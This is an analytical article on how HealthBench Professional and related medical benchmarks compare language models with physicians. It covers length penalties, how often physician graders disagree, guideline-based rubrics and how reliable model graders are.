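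The table gives much less support to "models outperform doctors" than the headline did, because only ChatGPT for Clinicians was demonstrably ahead of the physicians in April 2026. Its lead was 15.3 points, and OpenMFM reports a p-value of 3.7 × 10⁻¹⁰, which implies a standard error of about 2.4 points on the difference. If the error is similar for the other models, base GPT-5.4's 4.4-point lead falls just short of the usual threshold for significance, and Claude Opus 4.7's 3.3-point lead could easily be chance. Gemini 3.1 Pro tied with the physicians, and Grok 4.20 did clearly worse.

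Much of its lead came from paperwork.

| Type of task | Tasks | ChatGPT for Clinicians | GPT-5.4 | Physicians |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consultation | 236 | 51.0 | about 51 | 42.7 |
| Writing and documentation | 142 | 64.1 | 34.6 | 32.1 |
| Research | 147 | 67.0 | 58.1 | 56.3 |

(The scores are OpenMFM's and the counts are Cruz and Rey-Blanco's. OpenMFM's own counts don't add up to 525, whereas these reproduce the published totals for ChatGPT for Clinicians and the physicians almost exactly.)

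Writing and documentation make up 27% of the tasks but account for more than half of ChatGPT for Clinicians' 15-point lead over the physicians. Without them, the lead would be about nine points.

Physicians scored lowest on documentation, although they write notes and referral letters every working day. GPT-5.4's documentation score rose from 34.6 to 64.1 when it ran inside ChatGPT for Clinicians, which adds medical literature search and reusable templates for tasks such as referral letters. Something in that setup evidently brings the documents much closer to meeting the rubric criteria. It is less clear that the documents became twice as useful to the doctors who receive them, and The Decoder notes that some of the overall gain could reflect how OpenAI built the benchmark.

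### The length penalty

HealthBench Professional adjusts each score for length, so that a developer cannot raise a model's score just by making it wordier. *KMed-31B Technical Report* gives the formula:

adjusted score = s − c(ℓ − 2,000)

Here s is the reply's score as a fraction, ℓ is its length in characters and c is 0.0000294. Every 500 characters therefore lowers the score by 500 × 0.0000294 = 0.0147, or 1.47 points out of 100, which is the figure OpenMFM reports. A reply of 4,000 characters (about 650 words) loses 5.9 points.

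OpenMFM describes the adjustment as a penalty on text above 2,000 characters, but the formula as NAVER prints it also adds points to shorter replies. A reply of 500 characters gains 4.4 points, and an empty one would gain 5.9 if the formula were applied literally. If OpenAI adjusted the physicians' replies in the same way, the short ones got a small bonus.

The penalty is about the right size for its purpose. When OpenAI raised GPT-5.4's verbosity setting from low to medium, replies grew by about 1,300 characters and scored 3.9 points higher before adjustment, according to OpenMFM. The adjustment removes 3.8 of those points.

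Correcting for length can also reverse a ranking. With reasoning on and no length correction, NAVER's KMed-31B had beaten GPT-5.6 Sol on HealthBench Hard by 15 points. With reasoning off and the correction applied, KMed-31B scored 25.3 and GPT-5.6 Sol 41.2. Without the correction, KMed-31B would still have led by about three points with reasoning off. Its replies averaged about 4,100 characters, compared with 1,700 for GPT-5.6 Sol, and HealthBench Hard has a steeper length penalty of 3.9 points per 500 characters.

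The length penalty can raise a system's score even when its replies do worse on the rubrics, as TietAI's own experiment with MDIA shows. MDIA is a system of several cooperating model components, built on Google's Gemini models. When Cruz and Rey-Blanco capped its replies at 3,000 characters, the average length dropped from 4,383 to 2,789, which on its own should have added 4.7 points. The score rose by only 1.1 points, so the shorter replies must have lost about 3.6 points on the rubrics.

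It is unclear whether those replies became better or worse for a clinician. Cruz and Rey-Blanco object that the formula penalizes a reference or a warning about a patient's other medicines as much as it penalizes padding. They want clinicians to check how quality changes with length before a benchmark assumes the relationship is linear.

### A panel of physicians in place of a rubric

In June 2026 OpenAI published a comparison that did not use a checklist. Physicians again wrote replies with unlimited time and internet access but no AI, this time to what OpenAI calls representative health conversations. A separate panel of physicians compared these with replies from several generations of models, reviewing 3,500 responses in all. The panel assessed accuracy, communication, completeness, instruction following and how much a reply helped with a health decision.

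The panel rated GPT-5.5 Instant, the model that free users of ChatGPT get, above both the physicians and the older GPT-4o on all five criteria. Its highest score was 89.9% for instruction following, according to The Decoder's *ChatGPT's new health upgrade beats doctor-written answers, OpenAI says*. The panel also found that the model missed warning signs and needed referrals less often than the physicians did, and that it less often failed to ask for missing context or to fit its advice to local health care.

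This is in some ways the best of the three comparisons, because the conversations were meant to be typical and people judged the replies. The failures it found also matter to someone like the son, whose mother may lose her sight if the reply overlooks a warning sign. An extra paragraph of background would not have prevented those failures.

However, the announcement omits details a reader would need to weigh the result: how many physicians were on the panel, how often they agreed, and whether OpenAI hid who had written each reply.

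The length of the replies may also have influenced the panel, though the evidence for that is mixed. *Blinded Multi-Rater Comparative Evaluation of a Large Language Model and Clinician-Authored Responses* (2026) had three raters score each piece of diabetes advice, written by either a chatbot or clinicians. Word count had no significant relationship with any of the seven ratings of the chatbot's replies, including overall quality. Longer replies from clinicians were rated less empathetic, but length had no other clear effect on their ratings. Both comparisons are between replies by the same kind of author, so they can't rule out that raters favour chatbots partly because nearly all chatbot replies are long.

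### Whether the models outperform doctors

The three results agree and should not be dismissed, but they compare written replies to a single message. A doctor who sees the mother can feel the artery in her temple and ask follow-up questions. Hardly any doctors write full answers to strangers for a living, and OpenAI's physicians had no particular reason to be good at it.

The rubrics then reward a kind of thoroughness that doctors rarely practise in writing. Suppose that a physician answers the son like this:

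> If she's over 50, she needs to see a doctor today. If her sight has dimmed or gone, even briefly, she needs to be taken to the emergency department now.

On the rubric sketched earlier for his message, this short reply scores 18 of 26 points, or 69%. A 3,000-character reply that also asks about his mother's scalp and addresses his question about ibuprofen scores 100%. Adjusting for length narrows the gap from 31 percentage points to about 22. The longer reply is better because it addresses the ibuprofen question, but both would get his mother to a doctor in time, and he is perhaps more likely to act on the short one.

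Models also lose most of their points through omissions. *Cura 1T* (2026) found that its base model's failures on HealthBench Professional and HealthBench Hard came far more from missing items than from penalties for doing something wrong. Some of the items are quite specific. Cruz and Rey-Blanco mention that MDIA missed a point about a 2004 meta-analysis of tube feeding, which a specialist could leave unnamed and still give sound advice on feeding a patient. At least part of the reason a physician working in their own specialty, with unlimited time, earns only 43.7% of a colleague's points is probably what the colleague chose to list.

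However, OpenAI rated difficulty by its own models' performance and filled the benchmark with cases they handled poorly. Nobody selected cases that physicians find hard. All else equal, this should lower the scores of OpenAI's models relative to those of physicians and of Claude or Gemini, and make the lead of ChatGPT for Clinicians more impressive.

The scores fit this argument only in part. On typical tasks from ordinary use, ChatGPT for Clinicians scored 69.0 and the physicians 55.7. On difficult tasks from ordinary use, the two were statistically tied (p = 0.60), as expected if the selection hurt the model. Cruz and Rey-Blanco count 256 typical tasks, 269 difficult ones and 191 adversarial ones. If the adversarial tasks all belong to the difficult group, only 78 difficult tasks came from ordinary use. In that case, ChatGPT for Clinicians must have led by about 24 points on the adversarial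 tasks to produce the overall averages.

The model's lead was largest on the tasks that physicians had designed to trip up a model, possibly because the traps in such tasks can catch people too. Cruz and Rey-Blanco describe a request to translate a patient's instructions for loperamide, a diarrhoea medicine, when the patient also has a fever and should not take it. A physician asked for a translation might simply translate. Chance probably also contributes. A chatbot's replies vary, so a task chosen for the benchmark because of one bad reply will often get a better one on the next attempt. For both reasons, the handicap for OpenAI's models is smaller than the 3.5-fold enrichment suggests. With 78 tasks, the tie on difficult everyday work could hide a real difference in either direction.

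### Checks from outside OpenAI

Several teams have run HealthBench Professional themselves. MDIA scored 62.7, with a standard error of 2.3, using OpenAI's choice of grader. NAVER used a different grader with reasoning off and got length-adjusted scores of 59.1 for GPT-5.6 Sol and 57.8 for Claude Opus 5. *InclusionMed* (2026), a collaboration that evaluates medical AI, ran 22 models eight times on every task. It had dropped the original HealthBench because the models' scores on it were too close together.

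In the InclusionMed runs, GPT-6 Astra scored between 56.5 and 74.0 in each of six named specialties. The best general models of late 2026 have therefore probably reached the level that only ChatGPT for Clinicians had reached in April. Other models have not. For example, Qwen3.8 Max scored below the physicians' overall average of 43.7 in all six specialties. The ten leading models all did better at communicating with patients (a median of 69.1) than at clinical decisions (55.5), and their median for medical calculations was 47.0.

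All of these runs tested models only. The physicians' score of 43.7 still comes from OpenAI, based on one set of replies and one grader, and outside teams copy it into their tables. Small differences in procedure can also change a model's score by as much as the gaps being compared. In 115 of the 525 tasks, the user has sent a follow-up message, such as a request for a table of the foods just discussed. Cruz and Rey-Blanco found that giving their system only the last message lowered its score by about six points, and they could not find out which method OpenAI had used. They have asked OpenAI to publish the individual replies behind its averages so that others can grade them again.

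An independent comparison needs new replies from physicians, and few teams have paid for them. *Bridging the Post-discharge Gap* (2026) is one of the closer attempts. In that study, 16 physicians in six specialties blindly scored replies to 85 questions from patients who had left hospital. They rated the physicians' replies below those of every AI system on both accuracy and completeness. This agrees with OpenAI's results and doesn't depend on OpenAI's rubrics or grader, but the team was testing its own system, Healink. Google's Med-PaLM 2 study had a similar outcome and the same weakness. The physicians in the Healink study also ranked the AI systems differently than the language models used as automatic graders did.

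## How often physicians disagree on whether a criterion is met

A rubric lists what a good reply should contain, but a grader still has to decide whether a particular reply contains it. Suppose that a chatbot tells the son, "It would be sensible to get her seen in the next day or so, especially if she's older." His rubric gives 8 of its 26 points for saying that a doctor should see her the same day if she is over 50. A strict physician would mark this criterion as not met, because "the next day or so" could mean tomorrow. Another might mark it as met, thinking that the son would understand the urgency. The reply's score would differ by 31 percentage points depending on which physician graded it.

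OpenAI collected physicians' grading decisions for HealthBench's meta-evaluation, which compares the benchmark's model grader with physicians. For each decision, a physician read a conversation, a model's reply and one consensus criterion, then marked the criterion as met or not met. In February 2026, Borgohain and Mariathas re-analysed the data, which contain 60,896 decisions by 186 physicians on 29,511 cases. A case is one criterion applied to one reply. At least two physicians graded each case, and in 22.5% of cases (about 6,600) they did not all agree.

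HealthBench's developers had suggested many reasons why physicians disagree, including ambiguous criteria, ambiguous conversations, and differences in physicians' specialties and risk tolerance. Borgohain and Mariathas set out to estimate how much each reason matters, which the developers had not done.

### Agreement beyond chance

The physicians agreed in 77.5% of cases, but graders would often agree by chance because the physicians marked 77% of criteria as met. If two graders ignored the replies and each marked a random 77% of criteria as met, both would choose "met" in 0.77² = 59% of cases and "not met" in 0.23² = 5%. They would agree in about 65% of cases and split in about 35%.

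Cohen's kappa measures how far two graders exceed this chance level:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance. For the physicians it is roughly

(0.775 − 0.646) / (1 − 0.646) ≈ 0.36.

This is an approximation because exactly two physicians graded 94.1% of the cases, but up to five graded the others, and a larger group is more likely to include a dissenter. Borgohain and Mariathas also calculated disagreement between pairs of graders, which was about 22.0% and would give a kappa of 0.38.

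The choice of kappa formula matters more than this small correction. The Med-PaLM 2 study used a version that assumes chance would split yes-or-no ratings evenly. On the HealthBench decisions, that version would give 0.55, which would make agreement look much stronger for the same verdicts.

### Strict physicians, hard criteria and everything else

Borgohain and Mariathas used variance decomposition to find out where the disagreement comes from. If each "met" counts as 1 and each "not met" as 0, the decisions average about 0.76. The method estimates how much of the variation around that average is associated with known features of each decision, such as the physician who made it and the criterion being judged. If some physicians passed nearly everything and others almost nothing, the physician's identity would account for much of the variation. If models nearly always met some criteria and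 rarely met others, the criterion would account for much of it. The remainder is the variation that neither explains.

| Source of variation in the decisions | Share |
|---|---|
| Which physician graded | 2.4% |
| Which criterion the physician applied | 15.8% |
| Remainder | 81.8% |

Physicians therefore differ little in general strictness. The 2.4% corresponds to a standard deviation of about 7 percentage points, so a physician stricter than five out of six colleagues would mark about 69% of criteria as met, compared with an average of 76%. OpenAI could not have solved the problem by dropping a few harsh graders, because the share of split cases fell by only 0.06 percentage points when Borgohain and Mariathas removed the votes of seven outlying physicians.

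How often physicians disagree depends little on the criterion, even though some criteria are clearly harder to meet than others. When the researchers analysed whether physicians split, instead of how they voted, the criterion accounted for only 3.6% to 6.9% of the variation, depending on the method. The rate of split cases ranged from 19.2% for criteria about handling uncertainty to 30.0% for criteria about seeking context. It was 25.8% for emergency referrals, where a wrong decision could harm a patient.

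Borgohain and Mariathas interpret the large remainder as two kinds of noise, using terms from *Noise* by Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein. Pattern noise arises when a physician who is generally no stricter than others reacts differently to one case, perhaps because of a memorable patient. Occasion noise arises when the same physician would decide differently on another day.

But some of the remainder must reflect differences between cases rather than noise, because the statistical model has no term for the case. If one reply plainly tells the woman whose husband has had a stroke to call an ambulance, and another plainly doesn't, physicians will agree on each reply. Their verdicts will still differ between the two replies, and much of that difference ends up in the remainder.

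A rough calculation can separate disagreement among physicians from real differences between replies. For yes-or-no decisions, the variance among graders of the same case is half the share of pairs that disagree, or about 0.22 / 2 = 0.11. That is about 61% of the total variance of 0.18. Subtracting the 2.4 points for general strictness leaves about 59 points of disagreement specific to the case. The other 23 points of the 81.8% come from differences between replies that physicians recognise and agree on. Disagreement is still the largest part of the variation, but its share is well below 81.8%.

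### Looking for cases that will split

If a developer could predict which cases would divide physicians, it could rewrite those cases or send them to more graders. Most of the predictors Borgohain and Mariathas tried were close to useless.

The researchers used a language model to assign each conversation to one of 26 medical specialties. Physicians disagreed on 20.8% of the family medicine cases, 24.1% of the emergency medicine cases and 25.0% of the ophthalmology cases. Disagreement varied somewhat overall, but none of the 300 comparisons between two specialties was statistically significant after correction. Grading within their own specialty made no detectable difference, but that test was weak because the researchers had to guess each physician's specialty from the cases that physician had graded.

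The wording of the criteria also explained little. Three language models classified statements in the criteria as factual, procedural or normative, meaning that they call for a judgment about what is appropriate. Physicians split slightly more often on the more normative criteria. But even together with the length of the criterion and the reply, this explained only about 1.2% of the variation in splits. (The three models agreed only moderately on which statements were normative, with a kappa of 0.43, so the classification itself is uncertain.)

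Next, the researchers converted the text of each case into an embedding, a list of 3,072 numbers that represents its meaning, and trained a program to predict splits from it. They measured how often the program rated a randomly chosen split case as more likely to split than a randomly chosen unanimous one. Guessing would be right 50% of the time. The program was right 48.5% of the time, and a simpler one that used features such as word counts was right 58% of the time. An embedding model trained on medical text might do better, but for now a developer cannot use software to find the contentious cases from their text.

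Physicians split more often on borderline replies. Borgohain and Mariathas measured a reply's quality by the share of physicians' decisions that went in its favour. Physicians split on only 1.9% of cases where that share was above 94%, and on 38.5% where it was below half. This is partly circular, because a reply with nearly unanimous approval can have few disagreements. When the researchers excluded the decision in question from the quality calculation, the effect remained but explained only 3.0% of the variation. The result is clearer for good replies than for bad ones, since the lowest group ranges from very poor replies to ones that narrowly failed.

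### Missing facts and medical uncertainty

Missing context was the more useful predictor. For 8,526 of the cases, physicians had already labelled the conversation by its type of uncertainty in a separate group decision. Uncertainty is reducible when it comes from missing facts or ambiguous phrasing, and irreducible when the medical evidence is inconclusive.

| Uncertainty in the conversation | Cases | Share on which physicians split |
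|---|---|---|
| None | 2,730 | 13.2% |
| Irreducible only | 2,376 | 13.4% |
| Some reducible | 3,420 | 28.0% |

Physicians split on 28% of cases when facts were missing and on 13.2% when there was no uncertainty, so the odds of a split were about two and a half times as high when facts were missing (odds ratio 2.55). Genuine medical uncertainty had no detectable effect. In a second set of labels, physicians also split more often when context was missing, on 35.3% of cases from conversations without enough context and 25.8% of cases from those with enough.

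The son's message has both kinds of uncertainty. *ClinAlign* (2026), which classifies health questions in a similar way, defines reducible uncertainty as missing details that a follow-up question could supply, and irreducible uncertainty as something that only an examination or a test can resolve. The son can give his mother's age, but he cannot tell whether her artery is inflamed.

The missing age would divide graders, even if they read the reply correctly, because they may imagine different patients. A physician who imagines a woman of 74 will want the warning in the first line, while one who imagines a woman of 45 may find the same warning alarmist and prefer a question about her teeth. But where the evidence itself is unsettled, both physicians know that nobody has the answer, so they can agree that a good reply should say so.

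That explanation is plausible, but the data do not establish it, because Borgohain and Mariathas report no adjustment for which criterion the physicians were applying. Conversations that lack facts may more often come with a criterion about asking for them, and physicians split most often on criteria about seeking context. They may disagree about how many questions a chatbot should ask, whatever the conversation. Researchers could test which explanation is right by adding the missing facts to some of the conversations and having physicians apply the same criteria to both versions.

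Adding the facts would also make the test less realistic. If every user gave an age, a full history and all relevant symptoms, physicians would disagree less often, but the benchmark would no longer measure whether a model identifies missing information. The labels explained only 3.4% of the variation in disagreement, so most disagreement would probably remain even with complete information.

### How pathologists compare

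Physicians also disagree when making diagnoses. For comparison, Borgohain and Mariathas cite field trials of the DSM-5, the American manual of psychiatric diagnoses, in which agreement on major depression reached a kappa of only 0.28. They also cite a well-known study of breast biopsies, in which pathologists examine tissue under a microscope for cancer.

Elmore, Longton and colleagues (2015) had 115 American pathologists each read 60 slides for *Diagnostic Concordance Among Pathologists Interpreting Breast Biopsy Specimens*. The pathologists chose among four diagnoses, from benign tissue to invasive cancer. Their answers matched those of an expert panel 75.3% of the time, close to the 77.5% agreement on HealthBench.

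| Panel's diagnosis | Pathologists who agreed |
|---|---|
| Benign without atypia | 87% |
| Atypia (abnormal cells that are not cancer) | 48% |
| Ductal carcinoma in situ (abnormal cells confined to the milk ducts) | 84% |
| Invasive cancer | 96% |

Pathologists' readings show a pattern similar to the one for borderline replies. Pathologists nearly always recognised invasive cancer and usually recognised benign tissue and carcinoma in situ, but agreed with the panel on fewer than half of the readings of atypia, which lies between benign tissue and carcinoma in situ.

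The totals are similar, but agreement beyond chance differs widely. With four possible diagnoses, none of them dominant, the pathologists would match the panel by chance only about 28% of the time, so their kappa works out to about 0.66. HealthBench's physicians had two options and chose one of them 77% of the time, so chance matches were more likely and their kappa works out to only about 0.36.

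Elmore and colleagues, however, compared individuals with a panel's agreed diagnosis, while the HealthBench figure compares individuals with each other. *Clinical Value of RNA Sequencing–Based Classifiers* is a closer match. In that study, three pathologists graded breast tumours, and pairs of them agreed 74.8% of the time, with an average kappa of 0.58. Agreement on HealthBench criteria is worse by kappa, although the raw percentage is slightly higher. This is perhaps because pathologists train for years to apply the same categories to the same kind of slide, while almost no physician has trained to grade chatbots.

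The biopsy research also tested whether pathologists agreed with their own earlier diagnoses, which HealthBench did not do with its physicians. In *Diagnostic Reproducibility* (2017), pathologists read the same 60 specimens twice, at least nine months apart. They repeated their own diagnosis for 92% of invasive cancers, 84% of carcinomas in situ and 53% of cases of atypia, according to a summary in *Photon Absorption Remote Sensing Imaging of Breast Needle Core Biopsies*. For atypia, pathologists were not much more likely to agree with their own earlier reading than with the expert panel. Much of the apparent disagreement between pathologists may therefore come from individual pathologists being inconsistent.

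No physician graded the same HealthBench case twice, so nobody can make this comparison for rubric criteria. Borgohain and Mariathas suggest that inconsistency within a person could make up 20% to 40% of their remainder, but they base this on the atypia result and cannot check it. If physicians waver at random, a developer can approach a stable verdict by averaging more votes. But if they hold different views about how much to warn a worried son, more votes will only measure more precisely how divided the profession is. OpenAI could find out how much of the disagreement is random by slipping some old cases into a later round of grading.

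The figures also apply only to the 34 consensus criteria. They don't cover HealthBench's more than 48,000 other criteria, each written for a single conversation. Physicians might agree more on these when they are specific, such as requiring a particular dose. But they might agree less because several physicians validated the consensus criteria, while a criterion for one conversation may reflect what one physician happened to think of. If physicians disagreed at a similar rate on these criteria, two of them applying a ten-criterion rubric would disagree on about two.

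Disagreement over whether a criterion is met affects a model's overall score less than the score of any single reply, because verdicts that are randomly too harsh or too lenient largely cancel out over 5,000 conversations. Errors don't cancel out when physicians share a tendency to be too harsh or too lenient, however many of them vote, or when the criterion itself is wrong.

### Criteria taken from clinical guidelines

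Physicians can agree that a reply meets a criterion even if the criterion itself is bad medicine. Mutisya, Gitau and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Evidence Hierarchies in Medical Language Benchmarks*, criticise HealthBench for relying on expert opinion, which evidence-based medicine ranks below systematic reviews and trials. They argue that this risks building the habits of individual clinicians and regions into the standard. They think the risk is greatest in poorer countries, where local guidelines may differ from what HealthBench's criteria reward. Its thin coverage of neglected tropical diseases adds to the problem there.

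A physician in Boston writing a rubric for a child with a fever might give points for fluids, rest and a list of warning signs. But where malaria is common, a reply that included all of these and didn't mention a malaria test could be dangerous.

Mutisya and colleagues propose basing the points on clinical practice guidelines, the official recommendations that expert bodies draw up from research. Each criterion would link to a particular version of a guideline. Criteria with stronger evidence would count for more, as rated by GRADE, a common system for judging the certainty of medical evidence. Graders could override a guideline where the context required it, and later data on patient outcomes would feed back into the scoring. The paper presents the proposal as a roadmap for training models as well as testing them.

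Other teams have built parts of it. *GAPS* (2025) objects that HealthBench's physicians chose and weighted each point without a transparent reason for ranking one above another. It generates its own rubrics automatically from guidelines. *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) draws on about 40,000 documents in three tiers, with guidelines and safety regulations at the top, professional consensus statements in the middle, and textbooks and hospital procedures at the bottom. Every criterion that makes a medical claim links to the exact passage supporting it and includes details such as the document's version, the patients it covers and any threshold it sets. A physician who disputes a criterion can therefore look up its source, and a developer can find which criteria to revise when a guideline changes. The team acknowledges that its three tiers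 are not a validated grading system.

The main reply to Mutisya and colleagues is that guidelines seldom cover how to talk with a patient. In HealthBench, context awareness, communication quality and instruction following make up 28% of the criteria, and guidelines can settle only some of these. A guideline on giant cell arteritis can support treating the mother urgently, but it is unlikely to specify how many questions her son will tolerate or how to help him persuade her to see a doctor when she hates going.

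Guidelines can also fail on clinical matters. In *Health Policy Watch* (2026), a discussion on an online health forum, a team that turns guidelines into software for low- and middle-income countries reported frequent gaps, ambiguities and even significant errors. The team noticed these problems only when it tried to apply the guidelines at the bedside. This is one team's experience, but it comes from the settings that most concern Mutisya and colleagues.

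Kaul and Khurshid (2026), in *Position*, raise the more basic objection that guidelines are human syntheses that are often too coarse and can hide uncertainty and differences between patients. They would evaluate medical AI against real patients' outcomes after treatment, and they hope it will eventually help write guidelines instead of just following them. Such outcomes could show whether a recommended drug works, but they would be much harder to collect for a single chat, since the son may never report what happened to his mother.

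Better sources would not necessarily reduce the number of split votes either. The physicians in the meta-evaluation disagreed in 22.5% of cases even though they were applying the same criterion to the same reply. A grader could use a guideline to confirm that the mother needs to see a doctor the same day, but would still have to judge whether "the next day or so, especially if she's older" is close enough. A guideline could help where it supplied an exact threshold for a vague criterion. Borgohain and Mariathas found that wording had a small effect, which suggests the gains would be modest, though they could not test this well with only 34 criteria.

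### What to do with a split vote

A benchmark usually needs one verdict per criterion, and the simplest method is to take the majority vote. Inspect Evals does this when it tests model graders, and gives an example in which three of four physicians agree. But nearly all HealthBench cases have only two physician graders, so most splits are ties. Getting a third vote on every split case would require about 6,600 more decisions, adding 11% to the physicians' work.

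Even a clear majority can be wrong. In the biopsy study, two of the three panel members initially missed a tiny area of invasion in one specimen, so a majority vote would have recorded the cancer as non-invasive. The three then discussed the specimen and confirmed that the cancer was invasive.

Such a discussion is called adjudication. Graders who disagree compare their reasons, or a senior colleague decides, and the result becomes the official verdict. It works best when one person has seen something the others overlooked, such as the area of invasion or a warning in the last line of a long reply. It is also slow. The three panel members had disagreed on 60 of their 240 cases, and they held four full-day meetings to settle the diagnoses and prepare teaching material. At that pace, HealthBench's split cases would take more than 400 days. Adjudication also produces agreement whether or not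 the question has an answer. Elmore and colleagues say there is no evidence that their panel's diagnoses predict patients' outcomes better than the other pathologists' diagnoses do.

The remaining option is to keep the split and report it. If half of the physicians think a reply meets a 10-point criterion, the reply could earn 5 points. A developer could also publish one score for the cases where physicians agree and another for those where they don't. Borgohain and Mariathas favour preserving all the votes, because a single official answer makes a model that sides with a minority of physicians look the same as one that is simply wrong.

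Two votes are too few to show how much physicians disagree. If 90% of all physicians would mark a criterion as met, two chosen at random will still split 18% of the time, so a 1–1 vote may occur despite broad consensus. If the profession is evenly divided, two will agree half the time, so a unanimous vote may hide a real dispute. Reporting the split is most informative for matters such as tone or the number of questions, if perhaps five or ten physicians vote. Adjudication is easier to justify, despite its cost, for emergency referrals, where a developer needs to know whether the advice is safe.

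Physicians could also record how sure they are, which the choice between "met" and "not met" does not allow. This would take one extra click per decision. In the biopsy study, pathologists matched the expert panel on 82% of the slides for which they wanted no second opinion and on 63% of those for which they did, so their doubts were a fairly good guide to where they would disagree with the panel.

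## Whether a language model can stand in for the physician grader

OpenAI checked HealthBench's model grader, GPT-4.1, against the physicians in the meta-evaluation. The physicians disagreed with each other on 22.5% of the cases, so no grader could agree with all of them. The realistic target is for GPT-4.1 to agree with a physician about as well as another physician would.

### How macro F1 works

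Suppose a physician marks 77 of 100 criteria as met, the usual share in the meta-evaluation, and 23 as not met. A program that always outputs "met", without reading anything, would agree with the physician on 77% of the criteria.

Macro F1 exposes such a program. It starts with a separate score for each label:

F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN)

For the label "met", TP is the number of criteria that both the grader and the physician mark as met. FP is the number that only the grader marks as met, and FN is the number that only the physician marks as met. Macro F1 is the average of the F1 for "met" and the F1 for "not met", so the rarer label counts as much as the more common one.

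| | Program that always outputs "met" | Grader that reads the replies |
|---|---|---|
| "Met" verdicts the physician shares | 77 of 77 | 62 of 77 |
| "Not met" verdicts the physician shares | 0 of 23 | 15 of 23 |
| Overall agreement | 77% | 77% |
| F1 for "met" | 0.87 | 0.84 |
| F1 for "not met" | 0 | 0.57 |
| Macro F1 | 0.44 | 0.70 |

The grader in the last column finds 15 of the 23 unmet criteria, but it also marks as "not met" 15 that the physician marked as met. Half of its "not met" verdicts therefore disagree with the physician's, even though its macro F1 is 0.70. A grader that marked a random 77% of criteria as met would score about 0.50, so 0.70 is only about 0.20 above chance.

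*An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* uses the measure because it also works when "met" is the rarer label.

### GPT-4.1 against the physicians

GPT-4.1 reached a macro F1 of 0.709 on HealthBench, according to Borgohain and Mariathas. Physicians scored between 0.57 and 0.73 against each other, depending on the theme, so GPT-4.1 is near the top of their range. (DeLucia, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Same Verdict, Different Reasons*, give GPT-4.1's score as 0.79. They may have dropped a zero, so anyone citing the figure should check it against OpenAI's own paper.)

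Newer models are not clearly better graders. In *Agreement Without Alignment*, Han and Kim (2026) had five models, including Claude Opus 5.5, grade HealthBench cases and took the majority verdict. Compared with the physicians' majority verdict on the roughly 650 cases that had one, the models' verdict had a macro F1 of 0.681, or 0.619 with OpenAI's official grading instructions. The sample differs from OpenAI's, so this does not show that GPT-4.1 is the better grader, but it suggests that a more capable model will not solve the problem by itself.

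One reason is that the physicians' verdicts are an unreliable yardstick. Suppose that every criterion had a right verdict and that each physician independently found it 87% of the time. Two physicians would agree when both were right or both were wrong:

0.87² + 0.13² ≈ 0.77

If each physician graded correctly 87% of the time and their errors were independent, two physicians would agree about 77% of the time, which is close to their actual rate of agreement. A perfect grader would match a physician 87% of the time, only ten points more often. A grader that shared the physicians' common mistakes would appear more accurate than it was.

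If OpenAI replaced one of two physicians with GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1 and the remaining physician would agree about as often as the two physicians did. That is useful to know, but it doesn't show that the verdicts are right, or that GPT-4.1 makes the same mistakes as a physician.

GPT-4.1 is also a single grader, so if it habitually overlooks something, that affects the grading of every reply by every model. The meta-evaluation drew on 186 physicians, and any one physician's habits affected only a small part of the data. Using GPT-4.1 is a bit like hiring one physician of ordinary reliability to grade everything. The comparison between GPT-4.1 and the physicians, like the physicians' own agreement figures, covers only the 34 consensus criteria.

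### Tests on other benchmarks

Other teams have made similar comparisons. *JHealthBench-L* (Hisada, Orimo and colleagues, 2026) adapted part of HealthBench for Japan. *LiveMedBench* (Yan, Ji and colleagues, 2026) collected English and Chinese cases from online medical communities. MedHELM, a suite of medical tests published in *Nature Medicine* in 2026, uses a panel of models instead of a single grader. The MedHELM figures below are the ones Borgohain and Mariathas cite.

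| Benchmark | Measure | Physicians with each other | Models with physicians |
|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | Macro F1 | 0.57–0.73 by theme | 0.709 |
| JHealthBench-L | Macro F1 | 0.756 | 0.795–0.851 |
| LiveMedBench | Macro F1 | 0.89 | 0.76 |
| MedHELM | Intraclass correlation | 0.43 | 0.47 |

Hisada and colleagues built JHealthBench-L from 79 conversations with patients and other laypeople. GPT-5.5 translated them and proposed changes to suit Japanese health care. A specialist accepted or rewrote each change, and two other physicians reviewed the result. The changes concerned emergency numbers, helplines, insurance, blood pressure guidelines and the medicines available in Japan.

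In a conversation about chest pain, Claude Opus 5.5 told the user to call 119, Japan's ambulance number. The reply scored 84% on the localised criteria but 51% on the translated criteria, which still required a Brazilian emergency number and penalised leaving out aspirin. Of 54 replies to this message from 18 models, none met the translated criterion about calling an ambulance and 48 met the localised one. The grader need not have made a mistake, because a careful physician applying the translated criterion would have rejected the same replies.

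These differences barely affect the averages. Localisation raised the mean score by only 2.7 points and left the order of the models much the same (a rank correlation of 0.82). But when Hisada and colleagues regraded identical replies, 17.7% of verdicts on reworded criteria changed. Part of that is noise, since 7.3% of verdicts on unaltered criteria also changed.

Faults in OpenAI's criteria accounted for over a third of the problems the Japanese physicians corrected. One criterion deducted 8 points for telling a caller to follow the emergency dispatcher's instructions. A different rubric could both award 7 points and deduct 10 for the same advice about skipping a dose of an antidepressant. Even a grader that follows such a rubric exactly will produce the wrong score.

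The table's physician and model figures for JHealthBench-L come from different comparisons, so the models' better figures don't show that they grade better than the physicians. Two physicians graded one reply per conversation and agreed on 75.6% of 911 criteria, with a kappa of 0.51. The team then settled the physicians' disagreements through discussion and compared nine model configurations with the resulting reference verdicts. These verdicts are easier to match than a single physician's because the discussion removed some individual mistakes.

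Against the same reference, the two physicians scored 0.858 and 0.898, higher than any model. This comparison favours the physicians because the reference included their verdicts. A smaller check on English HealthBench cases avoids both problems. In that check, models scored 0.667 to 0.674 when compared with individual physicians, and physicians scored 0.728 when compared with each other.

*An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* has a fairer design for measuring physicians. Three senior physicians graded replies to 159 items. The team compared each of them with the other two and brought in a fourth where those two disagreed, so no physician's verdict counted towards their own reference. However, the rule for accepting the model grader is lenient. The grader passes if its macro F1 is at least the physicians' lower quartile, or if its 95% interval includes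 their mean. A smaller sample gives a wider interval, which makes it easier for the grader to pass.

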